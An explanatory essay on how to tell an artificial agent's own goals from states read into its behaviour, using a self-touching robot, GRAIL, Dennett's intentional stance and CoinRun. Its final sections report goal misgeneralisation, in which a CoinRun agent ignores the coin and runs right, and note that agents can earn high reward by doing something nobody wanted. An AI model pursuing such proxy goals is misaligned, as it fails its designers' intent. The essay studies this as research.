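# What counts as a goal inside an artificial agent

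## The question, the terms and the four conditions

In research on artificial agents, a goal is roughly a state inside the agent that represents some situation and steers the agent towards bringing it about. An artificial agent is a program or robot that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. Such agents have many internal states that represent things, but most of these are not goals. Some record where objects are, and others predict what will happen next. Psychologists, philosophers and roboticists have proposed ways to tell goals from other states, but they have not agreed on one. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) still opens with the question of what distinguishes goals from reflexes, habits and knowledge about the world.

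Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor, with a key on the floor at the left end and a locked door at the right end. It represents where it is, where the key is, that the door will open once the key turns in the lock, and the open door as the thing to bring about. Most people would call the last of these representations a goal. But the last two both concern an open door, so a list of everything the agent represents would include the open door twice without showing which entry was the goal.

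Once the agent sets off to the left, a fifth representation, that of having the key in hand, becomes relevant. This looks like a goal too, though the agent has it only because of the door. It is a sub-goal, a goal the agent holds because reaching it helps the agent reach another. A final goal is one the agent does not hold for the sake of another.

### The basic vocabulary

A world state is a way the agent's surroundings or body can be at a moment, whether or not the agent represents it. For example, a door can be locked even if the agent has never noticed the lock. An internal representation is a state inside the agent that stands for something and that other parts of the agent use as standing for it. If a number in the agent's memory rises whenever the door opens but no other part of the agent reads it, the number is not an internal representation, even though an engineer could use it to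 tell whether the door is open.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action ("without the key, go left" would be part of one). A world model is what the agent uses internally to predict what will happen, including what its own actions would lead to. The forecast about the door belongs to the world model.

A reward is a number that a learning algorithm uses to make the behaviour that led to it more or less likely, though people often treat it as the same thing as a goal. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by trial and error, relies on such numbers. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) points out that in the usual set-up the agent receives rewards for what it experiences but has no access to the function that computes them. An engineer could therefore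 write a function that returns 1 when the door opens, and successfully train an agent on it, without knowing whether anything inside the agent represents an open door.

It is also unclear what the number means. Giving a reward of 7 for the open door instead of 1, and no reward for anything else, leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Abel and Ho therefore treat reward as a notation for preferences among policies. They report a proof that some ways of sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable cannot be expressed by a standard reward function, which depends only on the latest state.

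### Four conditions from one definition

The definition that supplies the four conditions comes from developmental robotics, a field that builds robots which acquire skills in stages, somewhat as infants do. Mannella, Santucci and colleagues (2018), in *Know Your Body Through Intrinsic Goals*, needed it for a simulated robot that learns to touch its own body. For them a goal is something the agent represents internally, namely a state or event (or several) in its surroundings or its own body, and the representation has two properties. The agent can activate the representation even when the corresponding state is absent. And the active representation focuses behaviour on accomplishing the goal and generates a learning signal when the world comes to match it, an event they call goal matching. The second property contains two separate claims, and the phrase about accomplishment contains a third,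 so the definition comes apart as follows:

1. The representation refers to a future state.
2. The agent can activate it while that state is absent.
3. Once active, it commits the agent and drives its behaviour.
4. Reaching the state produces a learning signal.

Two of these go slightly beyond the original wording. Mannella and colleagues do not write "future", but accomplishment implies it, since an agent cannot accomplish what is already the case. They also do not write "commitment", which is stronger than focus. An agent is committed to a goal when the goal steers its action and keeps doing so until the agent reaches it, judges it impossible or drops it for a reason. An agent that turned its whole attention to the door, a second later to the key, and then to a stain on the wall would have focus at every moment but no commitment.

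An earlier wording from the same Rome laboratory is looser. Robohub's *Future robots will learn through curiosity and self-generated goals* (2016), by Gianluca Baldassarre and Vieri Giuliano Santucci, introduced the European project GOAL-Robots. They too require that the agent can activate the representation without perceiving the state. They also require activation to have "motivational effects", meaning that it can help to select and focus attention and behaviour, and can guide learning towards the goal. Unlike the 2018 wording, theirs does not require the agent to detect success. A robot that practised door-opening because its door goal was active, but never registered that a door had opened, could therefore meet the 2016 wording but not the 2018 one.

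The word "committed" comes from psychology. In their 2008 chapter *The Goal Construct in Psychology*, Andrew Elliot and James Fryer complained that researchers constantly used the term "goal" but hardly ever defined it. They proposed defining a goal as a "cognitive representation of a future object" that the organism is "committed to approach ...". *On Having a Goal* (Ramnerö and Törneke, 2014) quotes the passage that follows this definition, in which Elliot and Fryer call goal-directed behaviour proactive rather than reactive and say that the image of the future possibility causally influences present behaviour. Their account implies activation in absence, since the image influences behaviour before its object exists, but it does not mention learning.

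Their "or avoid" has no counterpart in the robotics definitions, and it makes the fourth condition hard to apply. If the agent's goal is to keep an alarm from sounding, there may be no moment when it reaches the goal, and so nothing for a matching signal to mark.

Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, define a goal as a representation of a future state that an agent is motivated to realize. They do have a learning signal, but they put it under a different heading: reward, in their vocabulary, is a signal that measures the agent's performance with respect to its current goal. Their illustration is a pair of skiers on the same slope, one looking for friends and the other racing a slalom, who find different outcomes rewarding because their goals differ. This reverses the textbook order, in which the reward comes first and fixes what the agent is after. (Readers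 who go to the paper should know that its authors use "state" for the environment as the agent represents it, which is not a world state in the sense above.)

*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) defines goals most simply, as "internal representations of desired states of the environment" that can guide action. Baldassarre and Santucci wrote it with several people who also worked on the survey by Colas and colleagues.

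| Definition | Future state | Active in absence | Commitment | Learning signal on reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elliot and Fryer (2008) | yes | implied | yes | no |
| Robohub (2016) | implied | yes | partly: can focus behaviour | no: guides learning, without a signal for success |
| Mannella and colleagues (2018) | implied | yes | partly: focuses behaviour | yes |
| Molinaro and Collins (2023) | yes | implied | partly: motivation | placed under reward |
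| Sigaud and colleagues (2023) | implied | not stated | partly: can guide action | no |

The agreement in the first three columns is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because the five definitions are not independent. Molinaro and Collins cite Elliot and Fryer for theirs, and three of the rows share authors. The definitions differ in the fourth column, where only Mannella and colleagues make the signal part of what a goal is. Their robot has no outside teacher, so it has to learn from its own detection of success.

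Abel and Ho characterise goals differently, as controlling rational behaviour and as compositional, meaning that they combine with one another and with knowledge about the world. The first property is close to commitment. The second is not among the four conditions, but it is a useful symptom of a goal. For example, an agent with the goal of opening the door should stop walking left when it learns that a spare key hangs beside the door. Combining goals is also different from combining the behaviours they produce. If the agent also has the goal of switching on a lamp at the left end of the corridor, averaging the two walks would leave it in the middle, whereas combining the goals first would lead it to visit both ends. Abel and Ho explicitly do not present their two properties as necessary and sufficient conditions, and the four conditions should be treated with the same caution.

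### Does a goal have to be a representation?

Behaviour analysts, who explain behaviour by its history of consequences, have long denied that a goal represents a future state. Ramnerö and Törneke cite B. F. Skinner, who took the sentence "I am looking for my glasses" as shorthand for something like "When I behaved this way before, I found my glasses." They add their own objection that the future has no objective features yet, so it is unclear what a goal could represent. But they concede that Skinner's translation works poorly for goals such as world peace, which nobody has a history of reaching.

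For an artificial agent, the objection about the future seems weaker than it did at first. The agent can build the representation from things it can already represent (doors, and being open) and hold it in memory now, even though the state that would match it is still in the future. Mannella and colleagues also give a reason to posit an internal state. A robot that learns to touch different parts of its body starts each movement from the same sensory state, so the stimulus alone cannot determine which movement follows. If the corridor agent stands on the same spot with the same view on two occasions, and reliably walks left on one and right on the other, something inside it must differ. This does not show that the difference is a goal, since it might be a memory of the previous trial. Mannella and colleagues did not test their hypothesis against stimulus-response alternatives.

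A definition can also do without representation by placing the goal in the world. *Where do goals come from?* (2014) defines a goal as an equivalence set of world states that an agent desires to achieve through its own action. "Equivalence set" is apt because states can differ in details that don't affect whether the goal is met. The door counts as open whether the key is still in the lock or back on the floor. But the set of all situations with an open door exists whether or not any agent cares about it. The definition relies on the word "desires" to connect the set to the agent, and that connection is what we need to find inside a machine.

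### The formal counterpart

Colas and colleagues turn Elliot and Fryer's definition into something a programmer can write down. They define a goal as a pair, g = (z_g, R_g). Here z_g is a compact encoding of the goal, usually a short list of numbers, and R_g is a goal-achievement function, which takes in what happens and returns a measure of progress towards the goal.

Three quantities describe each situation in the corridor: the agent's position x, whether it has the key (k = 1 or 0) and whether the door is open (d = 1 or 0). The door goal pairs a code z_door with a function R_door that returns 1 when d = 1 and 0 otherwise. The key goal likewise pairs z_key with a function that returns 1 when k = 1. A single function can serve every goal if it takes the code as an extra input: R(situation | z_g) = R_g(situation). The policy also takes the code as an input, which makes it a goal-conditioned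 policy. Given the same x, k and d, it may choose a different step under z_key than under another code.

The pair only partly meets the conditions. The code z_door can be present while the door is shut, which satisfies activation in absence, and R_door can supply the learning signal, but neither provides commitment. An agent might store a thousand such pairs and feed one to its policy, and only that one would influence its behavior. Training can also produce a policy that ignores the code, in which case the agent has an accurate encoding of the open door that doesn't affect what it does.

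The pair also contains no information about where the goal came from. In standard multi-goal training, engineers choose the goals and supply the reward functions; Colas and colleagues reserve the word "autotelic" for agents that generate their own goals. The four conditions don't restrict a goal's origin, so a goal that a user assigns can be the agent's goal, provided that the agent represents it and that representation guides its behavior. That goal is distinct from what the designers wanted. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Cartoni and Santucci, 2024) distinguishes purposes from the robot's internal representations of them, called desires, and from the specific states the robot aims at in a given setting. It treats the alignment of purposes and desires as an open problem.

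### A role that a representation can take up and lose

The conditions describe a role that the same representation can play at some times and not at others. *In search of a principled theory of the 'value' of knowledge* (Castelfranchi, 2016) makes this point most directly, arguing that a goal is not a special kind of representation and that the same visual image can serve as a belief about how things are in one case and as a state to achieve in another. Castelfranchi's reason is that an agent must compare what it perceives with what it was aiming at to register success, and the comparison works only if the two can match. The robot of Mannella and colleagues has this design, since it stores representations of the outcomes of its movements and can later activate them as goals.

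So the corridor agent's representation of the open door may begin as a record of something it saw, then appear in a forecast, then become a goal, and finally become a perception when the door opens. The claim that it is a goal is therefore incomplete without a time.

Castelfranchi disagrees with the four conditions because he thinks a goal need not be pursued at all. We are happy when our mother gives us a kiss, even if we did nothing to get one, and he takes this to show that the goal was there beforehand. The psychological literature often makes the same distinction by saying that commitment turns a goal one has into a goal one pursues, though *GOALIATH*, a recent theory of goal-directed behaviour, concedes that we lack a mechanistic understanding of how commitment does this. The four conditions require pursuit. That makes them easier to test, since pursuit leaves traces in behaviour, but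 it also means that a representation that is idle today fails the test, even if it would take control of behaviour tomorrow once the key turned up. Anyone examining an agent should keep a list of such candidates rather than discard them.

### The order of the checks

Most of the checks make little sense until an earlier one has succeeded. The first is whether the agent itself holds the representation, because an observer can read a goal into almost any orderly behaviour, even though nothing inside the agent may correspond to it. The second is direction of fit, which is whether a mismatch with the world calls for correcting the representation, as with a belief, or for changing the world, as with a goal. This check should distinguish the forecast that the door will open from the goal of opening it. The third is activation in absence. The fourth is commitment, which usually takes the most work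 to establish because it requires showing that behaviour depends on the representation and continues to do so when obstacles appear.

The learning signal comes fifth. A failure here should count for less than an earlier one, because many agents stop learning once their developers put them to use, and the definitions disagree about whether the signal is part of a goal. The last question is whether a goal is final or a sub-goal. This question applies to holding the key, but not to the agent's record of where the key was lying.

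## A robot built to meet all four conditions

The self-touching robot built by Mannella and colleagues is a useful example of an agent with goals because each of the four conditions corresponds to an identifiable part of its program. Its designers wanted to model how infants come to know their own bodies, and they hypothesized that infants set themselves goals rather than just moving at random. The robot could be a good example even if that hypothesis is wrong.

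The robot is simulated in a flat world. It has a torso and two arms with three joints each. Thirty touch sensors are spaced evenly along its outline, from one hand across the chest to the other, and each responds when a hand comes close. Sensors next to a hand respond only to the opposite hand, since otherwise they would never switch off. The robot has no vision, and its arms have no inertia. In each trial it chooses a touch to aim for and moves its arms until it senses that touch or time runs out.

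### From touches to goals

A self-organising map called the Goal Generator sorts the robot's touches into kinds. This type of neural network groups similar inputs without labels. The map has 25 units in a five-by-five grid, and each unit stores a prototype, a typical pattern of touch. The network's input is the increase in touch since the previous moment, so a hand that lies still on the chest produces no input. When a pattern arrives, the unit with the closest prototype wins, and learning shifts its prototype a little towards the new pattern. Early in training, the prototypes of neighbouring units shift too, so similar touches end up close together on the grid. If the winner responds strongly enough, it switches on and the other 24 stay off.

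An active unit in this map records what the robot has just felt. The goals are in a separate layer, the Goal Selector, which also has 25 units, each paired with one unit of the map. At the start of every trial, the selector switches on exactly one of its units. Suppose it switches on unit 12, and unit 12 of the map responds to touches on the chest. The robot's goal is then a touch on the chest, though it has not yet felt one in this trial.

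The active selector unit feeds into the Motor Controller, which has three parts. The first is a recurrent network (one whose units feed back into each other) that settles into a different arm posture for each goal. The second generates random swinging movements. The third is a memory that stores a running average of the postures in which the robot has achieved each goal. The recurrent network uses these averages as training targets.

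The balance between trained and random movement depends on ψ, the robot's estimate of its chance of achieving the selected goal. Mannella and colleagues call this its competence. Leaving out a scaling constant, the rule is:

arm command = ψ × (posture from the network) + (1 − ψ) × (random movement)

If unit 12 of the map switches on while unit 12 of the selector is on, the program registers a match, with the value 1, and the trial ends. If time runs out first, the value is 0. A component called the Predictor then corrects the estimate for that goal:

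new ψ = ψ + 0.35 × (match − ψ)

A slower signal, ξ, tracks improvement. It is a running average of how far the outcome has exceeded the prediction, with failures counted as zero rather than as negative numbers. The selector chooses goals at random but favours those with a high ξ, where the robot has recently done better than predicted. Once ψ is close to 1, success barely exceeds the prediction, so ξ fades and the selector stops favouring that goal.

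Competence also slows learning. As ψ rises, each new match changes the stored posture less. The prototype in the map also changes less as ψ rises, and as the average competence over all 25 goals rises.

### One trial in numbers

This example uses the published formulas and learning rates, but the starting values are invented, and each running average is updated only once for the whole trial. Suppose the robot's competence for goal 12 is 0.2, its average competence over all goals is 0.1, and ξ for goal 12 is also 0.1. The selector switches on unit 12. The arm command is then 20% trained posture and 80% random movement, and during one of the resulting movements the right hand brushes the chest. This switches on unit 12 of the map, which matches the unit the selector chose.

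The prediction was 0.2 and the outcome was 1, a surplus of 0.8, so ψ rises by 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28. The signal ξ moves a fifth of the way from 0.1 to 0.8. If the stored posture had the elbow at 40 degrees and the elbow was at 60 degrees on contact, the stored angle moves by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 of the 20-degree difference, or 16 degrees.

| Quantity for goal 12 | Before | After a match | After a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
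| Competence, ψ | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Improvement signal, ξ | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Trained share of the next arm command | 20% | 48% | 13% |
| Stored elbow angle | 40° | 56° | 40° |
| Factor scaling changes to the prototype | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.79 |

A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the selector favours goals with a higher ξ. At a temperature of 0.1, a value invented for this example, the selector would now be about four times as likely to pick goal 12 as a goal whose ξ is still 0.1.

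If the robot matched a new goal on every trial, ψ would rise from 0 to 0.35, 0.58, 0.73 and 0.82, while ξ would peak at about 0.32 on the third match and then decline. The selector would therefore favour the goal most strongly while the robot was still learning it. Learning took much longer in the simulations, presumably because the robot missed many times between matches.

### What the simulations showed

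Mannella and colleagues ran 20 simulations of 8,000 trials each, but their detailed results come from a single run, which they describe as representative of the average. In that run, the learned goals overlapped only partly and together produced touches over the whole body. The robot touched its chest very often, because both hands reach it easily, and its shoulders much less, because they are tucked into the angle between chest and arm.

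Competence rose to its maximum for all 25 goals, typically coming close to 100% after about 100 matches per goal. Movements were still getting quicker after 200 matches. The competence percentages are the robot's predictions of its own success, but the Predictor trains on actual matches, so training would correct a lasting overestimate. Once competence could no longer improve, the selector kept choosing goals, but at random and about equally often.

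Nobody had to program the list of touches that became the robot's goals. Some goals formed early, then disappeared and gave way to others before the set became stable. Goals for touches that random movement often produces formed first, and goals for harder touches formed later. The body also affected which goals formed. In a separate simulation, Mannella and colleagues crowded 20 of the 30 sensors into one third of the body, and the robot explored that region earlier than before and formed a different spread of goals.

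Mannella and colleagues conclude that this convergence depends strongly on the competence signals. Their evidence is limited, because they removed only the smoothing of ξ and report no run without the signals altogether. Without smoothing, the robot stopped concentrating on one goal over several trials, and learning failed to converge. This may be because the formula then reduces ξ to the latest surplus of outcome over prediction, so a single miss sets it to zero. With smoothing, a miss after the trial above would lower it only from 0.24 to 0.19. Mannella and colleagues tentatively suggest that staying with one goal stabilises both the goal and the skill, and that the robot can then build others on that base. They also call it critical that competence slows changes to the prototypes, but they don't report a run without that link.

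A different model provides some evidence on whether goals help a robot learn. In *Active exploration for body model learning through self-touch on a humanoid robot*, Gama, Shcherban and colleagues (2020) simulated a humanoid with artificial skin and found that it explored faster when it practised reaching for self-chosen targets than when it moved at random.

### Which part meets which condition

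**Reference to a future state.** The goal gets its content from the prototype in the map. An active selector unit is just a 1 in a list of 25 numbers, and it stands for a touch on the chest because of the prototype it is paired with. The touch counts as future because the selector unit turns on first and the robot then moves to bring the touch about. Nothing in the prototype itself marks the touch as future. Strictly speaking, the goal is an event, the onset of a touch, rather than a state, but the definition allows this.

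**Activation in absence.** The selector meets this condition because it switches a unit on before the touch occurs. Its choice depends on ξ and chance, and it gets no input from the touch sensors.

**Commitment.** The connection from the selector to the Motor Controller lets the goal steer the arms, and the selected unit stays on until a match occurs or the trial ends. To test whether the robot could recall its skills, Mannella and colleagues switched goals on by hand. An activated goal could trigger the movement that achieves it even when the robot's surroundings and posture gave no cue.

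The robot meets this condition less clearly than it first appears to. When ψ is zero, the arm command is entirely random, so the active selector unit determines what will count as success but has no influence on how the arms move. By the four conditions, the unit is not yet a goal, and it becomes one gradually as competence grows. Even after learning, pursuing a goal demands little of the robot. Only one goal is active at a time, nothing obstructs the arms, and an unsuccessful attempt ends when time runs out, whether or not the robot could still have succeeded. Across trials, ξ behaves more like what we usually mean by commitment, since it keeps the selector returning to a goal while there is progress and fades after repeated failure. But the selector still draws at random, so it can abandon a promising goal by chance.

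**Learning signal.** The match updates the Predictor and the stored posture, and through these it affects the arm movements, the choice of goals and the prototypes. Once ψ reaches 1, a match still occurs, but the correction to ψ is 0.35 × (1 − 1) = 0, so a fully trained robot has almost nothing to learn from success. Whether it still meets the condition depends on whether the signal must be driving learning now or only be able to.

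### The same touch as a record and as a goal

The map and the selector each have a unit 12, and both units get their content from one stored prototype. Activity in the map's unit records a touch on the chest, while activity in the selector's unit makes that touch the goal. The two units differ in when they come on and what they are connected to, which fits Castelfranchi's view that a goal is not a special kind of representation. If a hand accidentally brushes the forearm, a unit in the map comes on, but the robot does not try to touch its forearm again, because only the selector sends its activity to the arms.

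Having two separate layers also makes the match possible. If the robot used a single set of units for both goals and sensed touches, switching on unit 12 as a goal would look exactly like feeling a touch on the chest, and every trial would end in immediate success. An agent that uses one representation for both purposes needs some other way to track which use is current.

Later work from the same laboratory brings perception and action closer together. *Kick-starting concept formation with intrinsically motivated learning* (Mannella and Tummolini, 2023) builds on the Theory of Event Coding, a psychological theory in which perceived events and the effects of actions share one code. On this theory, a representation may become active because of a stimulus or because the agent generates it from within, and it is a goal only in the second case. In both cases, it leads the agent to select the movement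 that would produce the event. In the self-touching robot, a researcher can tell whether an active unit is a goal from its location alone. In an agent built as the theory describes, the researcher would have to find out what had activated the unit, because neither its location nor its tendency to prompt movement would show whether it was a goal.

### GRAIL: the same functions with visual goals

Two years before the self-touching robot, Santucci, Baldassarre and Mirolli (2016), in *GRAIL*, combined these functions in a simulated iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. GRAIL stands for Goal-Discovering Robotic Architecture for Intrinsically-Motivated Learning, where "intrinsically motivated" means that the robot learns from signals of its own progress, without a reward from outside. GRAIL detects changes in its surroundings, represents them as possible goals, selects one and chooses which of its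 resources to train for it. It then monitors whether it has achieved the goal and produces its own learning signal when it has. Santucci and colleagues tested it on four sets of reaching tasks.

Schillaci et al. (2021) describe both GRAIL's visual inputs and its goals as binary images, in which every pixel is either on or off. *Autonomous learning of multiple, context-dependent tasks* (Santucci, Montella and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of the mechanism, as inherited by a successor to GRAIL. The program subtracts each camera frame from the next, which leaves an image of 80 by 60 pixels showing only what has changed. If a sphere lights up when the robot touches it, the sphere appears in this image. The program stores the image if it is new and ties it to the first free unit of the goal selector. When the selector later chooses that unit, the stored image becomes active, and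 the program compares it with each new change in view. If the two overlap, the program produces a signal of 1, and otherwise the signal is 0. This signal trains the controller of the arm, the choice between the two arms and the predictor of success.

A stored image has the same two uses as a prototype in the self-touching robot. It first records a change the robot saw and later serves as the standard for success. The selector differs in that its units start blank and acquire goals as the robot discovers them.

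*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning of Multiple Interrelated Tasks* (Santucci, Baldassarre and Cartoni, 2019) reran the original architecture, GRAIL, on an iCub with six spheres that turned green when touched. The robot learned to light all six within about 1,700 trials, averaged over ten runs. In a second experiment, three spheres worked only when a certain feature of the environment was on, and the other three only when it was off. GRAIL's selector received no information about this feature, so the robot kept selecting goals that it could not reach at that moment. As a result, after 4,000 trials it had passed 80% success on only two of the six spheres. A version whose selector did receive the information learned all six in about 2,000 trials.

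This failure is relevant to commitment, which includes dropping a goal that the agent judges impossible. The original GRAIL predicted its chance of success for each goal only as an average over all circumstances, so it could not detect when a usually reachable sphere was inactive on a particular trial. Pursuing such a goal can also damage a skill. If a well-trained arm goes to the correct sphere and the sphere stays dark, the missing reward weakens the correct movement. The system in the 2019 paper prevents this by blocking the arm's learning when the predicted chance of success is zero, unless the robot succeeds anyway. *A Motivational Architecture for Open-Ended Learning Challenges in Robots* (Romero, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2025) applies GRAIL's goal-matching design to a real robot arm.

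### What the designers supplied

*Where do goals come from?* criticised robots of this kind in 2014 because their goals were handcrafted. The designer had to specify which variable the robot controlled and how it selected a goal. According to the paper, some robots chose their own goals to practise a skill but still could not determine which variable to control.

Much of this complaint applies to the self-touching robot. Mannella and colleagues decided that its goals would be increases in touch, gave it room for 25 of them, wrote the rule for selecting one and built in the comparison that produces a match. In GRAIL's successor, the designers coloured the arms blue so that the program could leave the robot's own movements out of its images of change. Learning determined which touches or sights became goals and how the robot achieved them, but the designers made it possible for a stored pattern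 to serve as a goal at all.

The robot therefore shows that a single agent built from fairly simple components can meet all four conditions. It gives us no reason to expect the same of a network trained on a task without a goal selector or a match signal. Such a network might develop something equivalent, or it might perform the task without it. A trained network also comes with no diagram like the self-touching robot's, which shows where to look for the current goal.

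The robot is useful for checking methods of finding goals because its goals are already known. A researcher might train a probe, a small classifier that reads information out of a network's internal activity, on the Goal Generator. The probe could detect very accurately where the robot has just been touched, and someone who didn't know the design might think the probe had found a goal. A method that leads to this mistake on a robot with 25 labelled goals is unlikely to do better on a network with no labels.

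## Separating the agent's own goals from goals read into its behaviour

A ball released on the side of a bowl rolls down and comes to rest at the bottom. An observer could predict this correctly by supposing that the ball has the goal of reaching the bottom, although nothing in the ball represents the bottom. This supposed goal is an attributed goal. When an observer attributes a goal to an artificial agent, the first check is whether anything inside the agent corresponds to that goal.

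Some writers would reject this check because they think that having a purpose just means behaving in a certain way. If they are right, an agent that reliably behaves as if it had a goal does have one.

### Purpose as feedback

An influential early statement of this view is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

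Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed studying an object only through its outputs and their relation to its inputs, ignoring its internal organisation. They call behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". The goal is a final condition in which the object has a definite relation to another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo qualifies, but a clock does not, because its orderly movement leads to no final condition. The object must also supply the energy for its own behaviour, which rules out the ball.

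"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" acknowledges that whether behaviour "may be interpreted" as directed at a goal is a vague test, so it singles out a narrower class, behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the remaining error corrects the action. If a torpedo guided this way points ten degrees to the left of a ship, the error turns it to the right, and the correction shrinks as the error does.

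Their account leaves out internal organisation, but their defence of the concept of purpose rests partly on a claim about what happens inside people. They argue that when we carry a glass of water to our mouth, we select a purpose and not a series of muscle contractions, and they call the purpose of such an act "a physiological fact".

### The thermostat and the intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, uses successful prediction rather than feedback as the criterion. We can predict what an object will do from its physics or from its design. We can also adopt what he calls the intentional stance, by treating the object as a rational agent, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicting that it will act on them. Dennett holds that a system really has beliefs and desires if this strategy reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour.

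Dennett attributes a goal to something only if doing so lets us predict behaviour that we could not already predict. Without this condition, everything would count as having goals. A lectern, for example, behaves exactly as it would if it wanted to stay where it is, but we can predict that it will stay there without attributing that desire to it.

A thermostat barely qualifies as a system with beliefs and goals. We can predict that it will turn off the boiler once it "believes" that the room is warm enough. But Dennett points out that nothing in the device makes its states about heat in particular, since the same controller with different attachments could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. As a designer adds senses and abilities, fewer such substitutions are possible, and the content of the states becomes more specific. Dennett sees no sharp line between thermostats and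 people.

Under the four conditions, a typical thermostat's setting is a candidate for a goal. Another part of the device compares the setting with the room's temperature, the setting stays the same while the room is cold, and moving it from 18 to 21 degrees changes what the boiler does. It is a poor candidate because the thermostat doesn't learn anything when the room reaches the set temperature, and it keeps the boiler running even if the room can never get that warm.

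A self-regulating heating element, made of a material that conducts less current as it warms, also settles near one temperature and compensates when someone opens a window, so it has negative feedback. But it has no separate setting that another part reads. An observer who had only a log of room temperatures might attribute the same goal to both devices, and would be wrong about how one of them works inside.

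### Dennett's reply to the demand for an inner representation

According to Dennett, we first discover that the intentional strategy works on some object, and then try to interpret some of its internal states as representations. A critic might say that we should attribute goals only where we have already found an internal representation. Dennett replies that this reverses the order, because only a state's role in regulating the behaviour of a system on which the strategy works could make it a representation at all.

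This is a good reply, and the definition of an internal representation used here incorporates much of it. A researcher can't tell what a pattern of activity in a network stands for from the pattern alone, and has to look at how the rest of the system uses it and what the system then does. The first check therefore requires studying behaviour.

Dennett also rejects the charge that attributed goals exist only in the observer's mind. He imagines Martians who can use physics alone to predict every movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares. They would still miss something real if they did not see that countless other finger movements and sounds would have placed the same order.

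But a real pattern in behaviour does not guarantee a matching pattern inside the agent. Dennett treats it as a separate empirical hypothesis that a roughly corresponding pattern in the brain produces the behaviour. He thinks some version of this hypothesis is probably, though not obviously, correct for people. The first check is meant to settle whether the same is true of an artificial agent.

### Two corridor agents that act alike

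Suppose the corridor has five squares, with the key on square 1 and the door at square 5. The agent's position, whether it has the key, and whether the door is open give 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 possible situations. A planner stores the open door as its target and uses a world model to search for the shortest sequence of actions that reaches it. Someone runs this planner once in each situation, records its first action in a table, and builds a second agent that only looks up its actions in that table.

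The two agents now act identically in all 20 situations, so watching the agents in them can't reveal which one is the planner. The planner represents the open door as something to bring about, while the table contains only entries such as "square 3, no key, door shut: go left".

A new situation might distinguish an agent that plans from one that looks up its actions in a table. If both agents detect a spare key beside the door, the planner can change its route, but the table has no entry for spare keys. Psychologists use a similar idea to separate goals from habits. As Abel and Ho describe it, an experimenter moves the water in a maze that a rat has learned. If the rat stops going to the old place, the experimenter takes that as evidence of a goal.

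But someone could add entries for spare keys too, so behaviour can rule out a particular table but never every possible table. The size of such tables counts against them, because each further yes-or-no feature of the corridor doubles the number of entries, and twenty more features would bring it to about 21 million. Dennett gives a similar argument for expecting some economical system of representation in the brain. The argument from size makes a pure table implausible for an agent that copes with great variety, but it doesn't show which goal the agent represents, or whether it represents one at all.

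### CoinRun

Even if an agent has a goal, its behaviour may fit several. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on 100,000 generated levels. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

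The researchers then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent's skills carry over to the new situation but it pursues something other than what earned the reward. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

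The agent might still have been heading for the wall rather than trying to reach the right-hand end, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, which suggests that it was simply moving right.

A second part of the same network, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come, and training uses these estimates to improve the policy, the part that chooses actions. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and in a comparison of 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The same training reward had therefore produced a critic that valued the wall and a policy that ran through it. Someone who took the critic's estimates for the agent's goal would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

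It is unclear whether the agent had a goal under the four conditions. The network had no memory and chose each action from the current image. A rule such as "go right, and jump if something is in the way" might explain much of the agent's behaviour without referring to any future state. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralisation can occur in a network that has not learned any internal process of optimisation, and that their work does not address whether their network had learned one.

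Later work confirmed the basic result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replicated it and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the training levels was enough for an agent to cope with coins anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, but the baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because an agent that ignores the coin will often bump into it. The paper attributes the small difference to better avoidance of monsters and lava, and notes that the standard agent kept moving right, past the coin. It also reports that an agent that went on learning in the changed levels, without any reward information there, did generalise correctly.

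### Three things people call the agent's goal

People use "the agent's goal" to mean what the designers want, the reward used in training, or the goal the agent itself represents. In CoinRun these three differ, and the goal an observer attributes to the agent differs from all of them.

| | In CoinRun | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| What the designers want | An agent that collects the coin wherever it is | Ask them |
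| The training reward | 10 for the coin, 0 for everything else | Read the code |
| The attributed goal | Getting as far to the right as possible | Compare predictions with behaviour in changed levels |
| What the agent represents as something to bring about | Not established | Examine its internal states and intervene on them |

Langosco and colleagues call the training reward the intended objective. This is harmless in CoinRun, where the reward matches what the designers want. When the two differ, an agent can earn a high reward by doing something nobody wanted, and the designers need a better reward. The CoinRun agent already had a suitable reward and needed more varied training levels.

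### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

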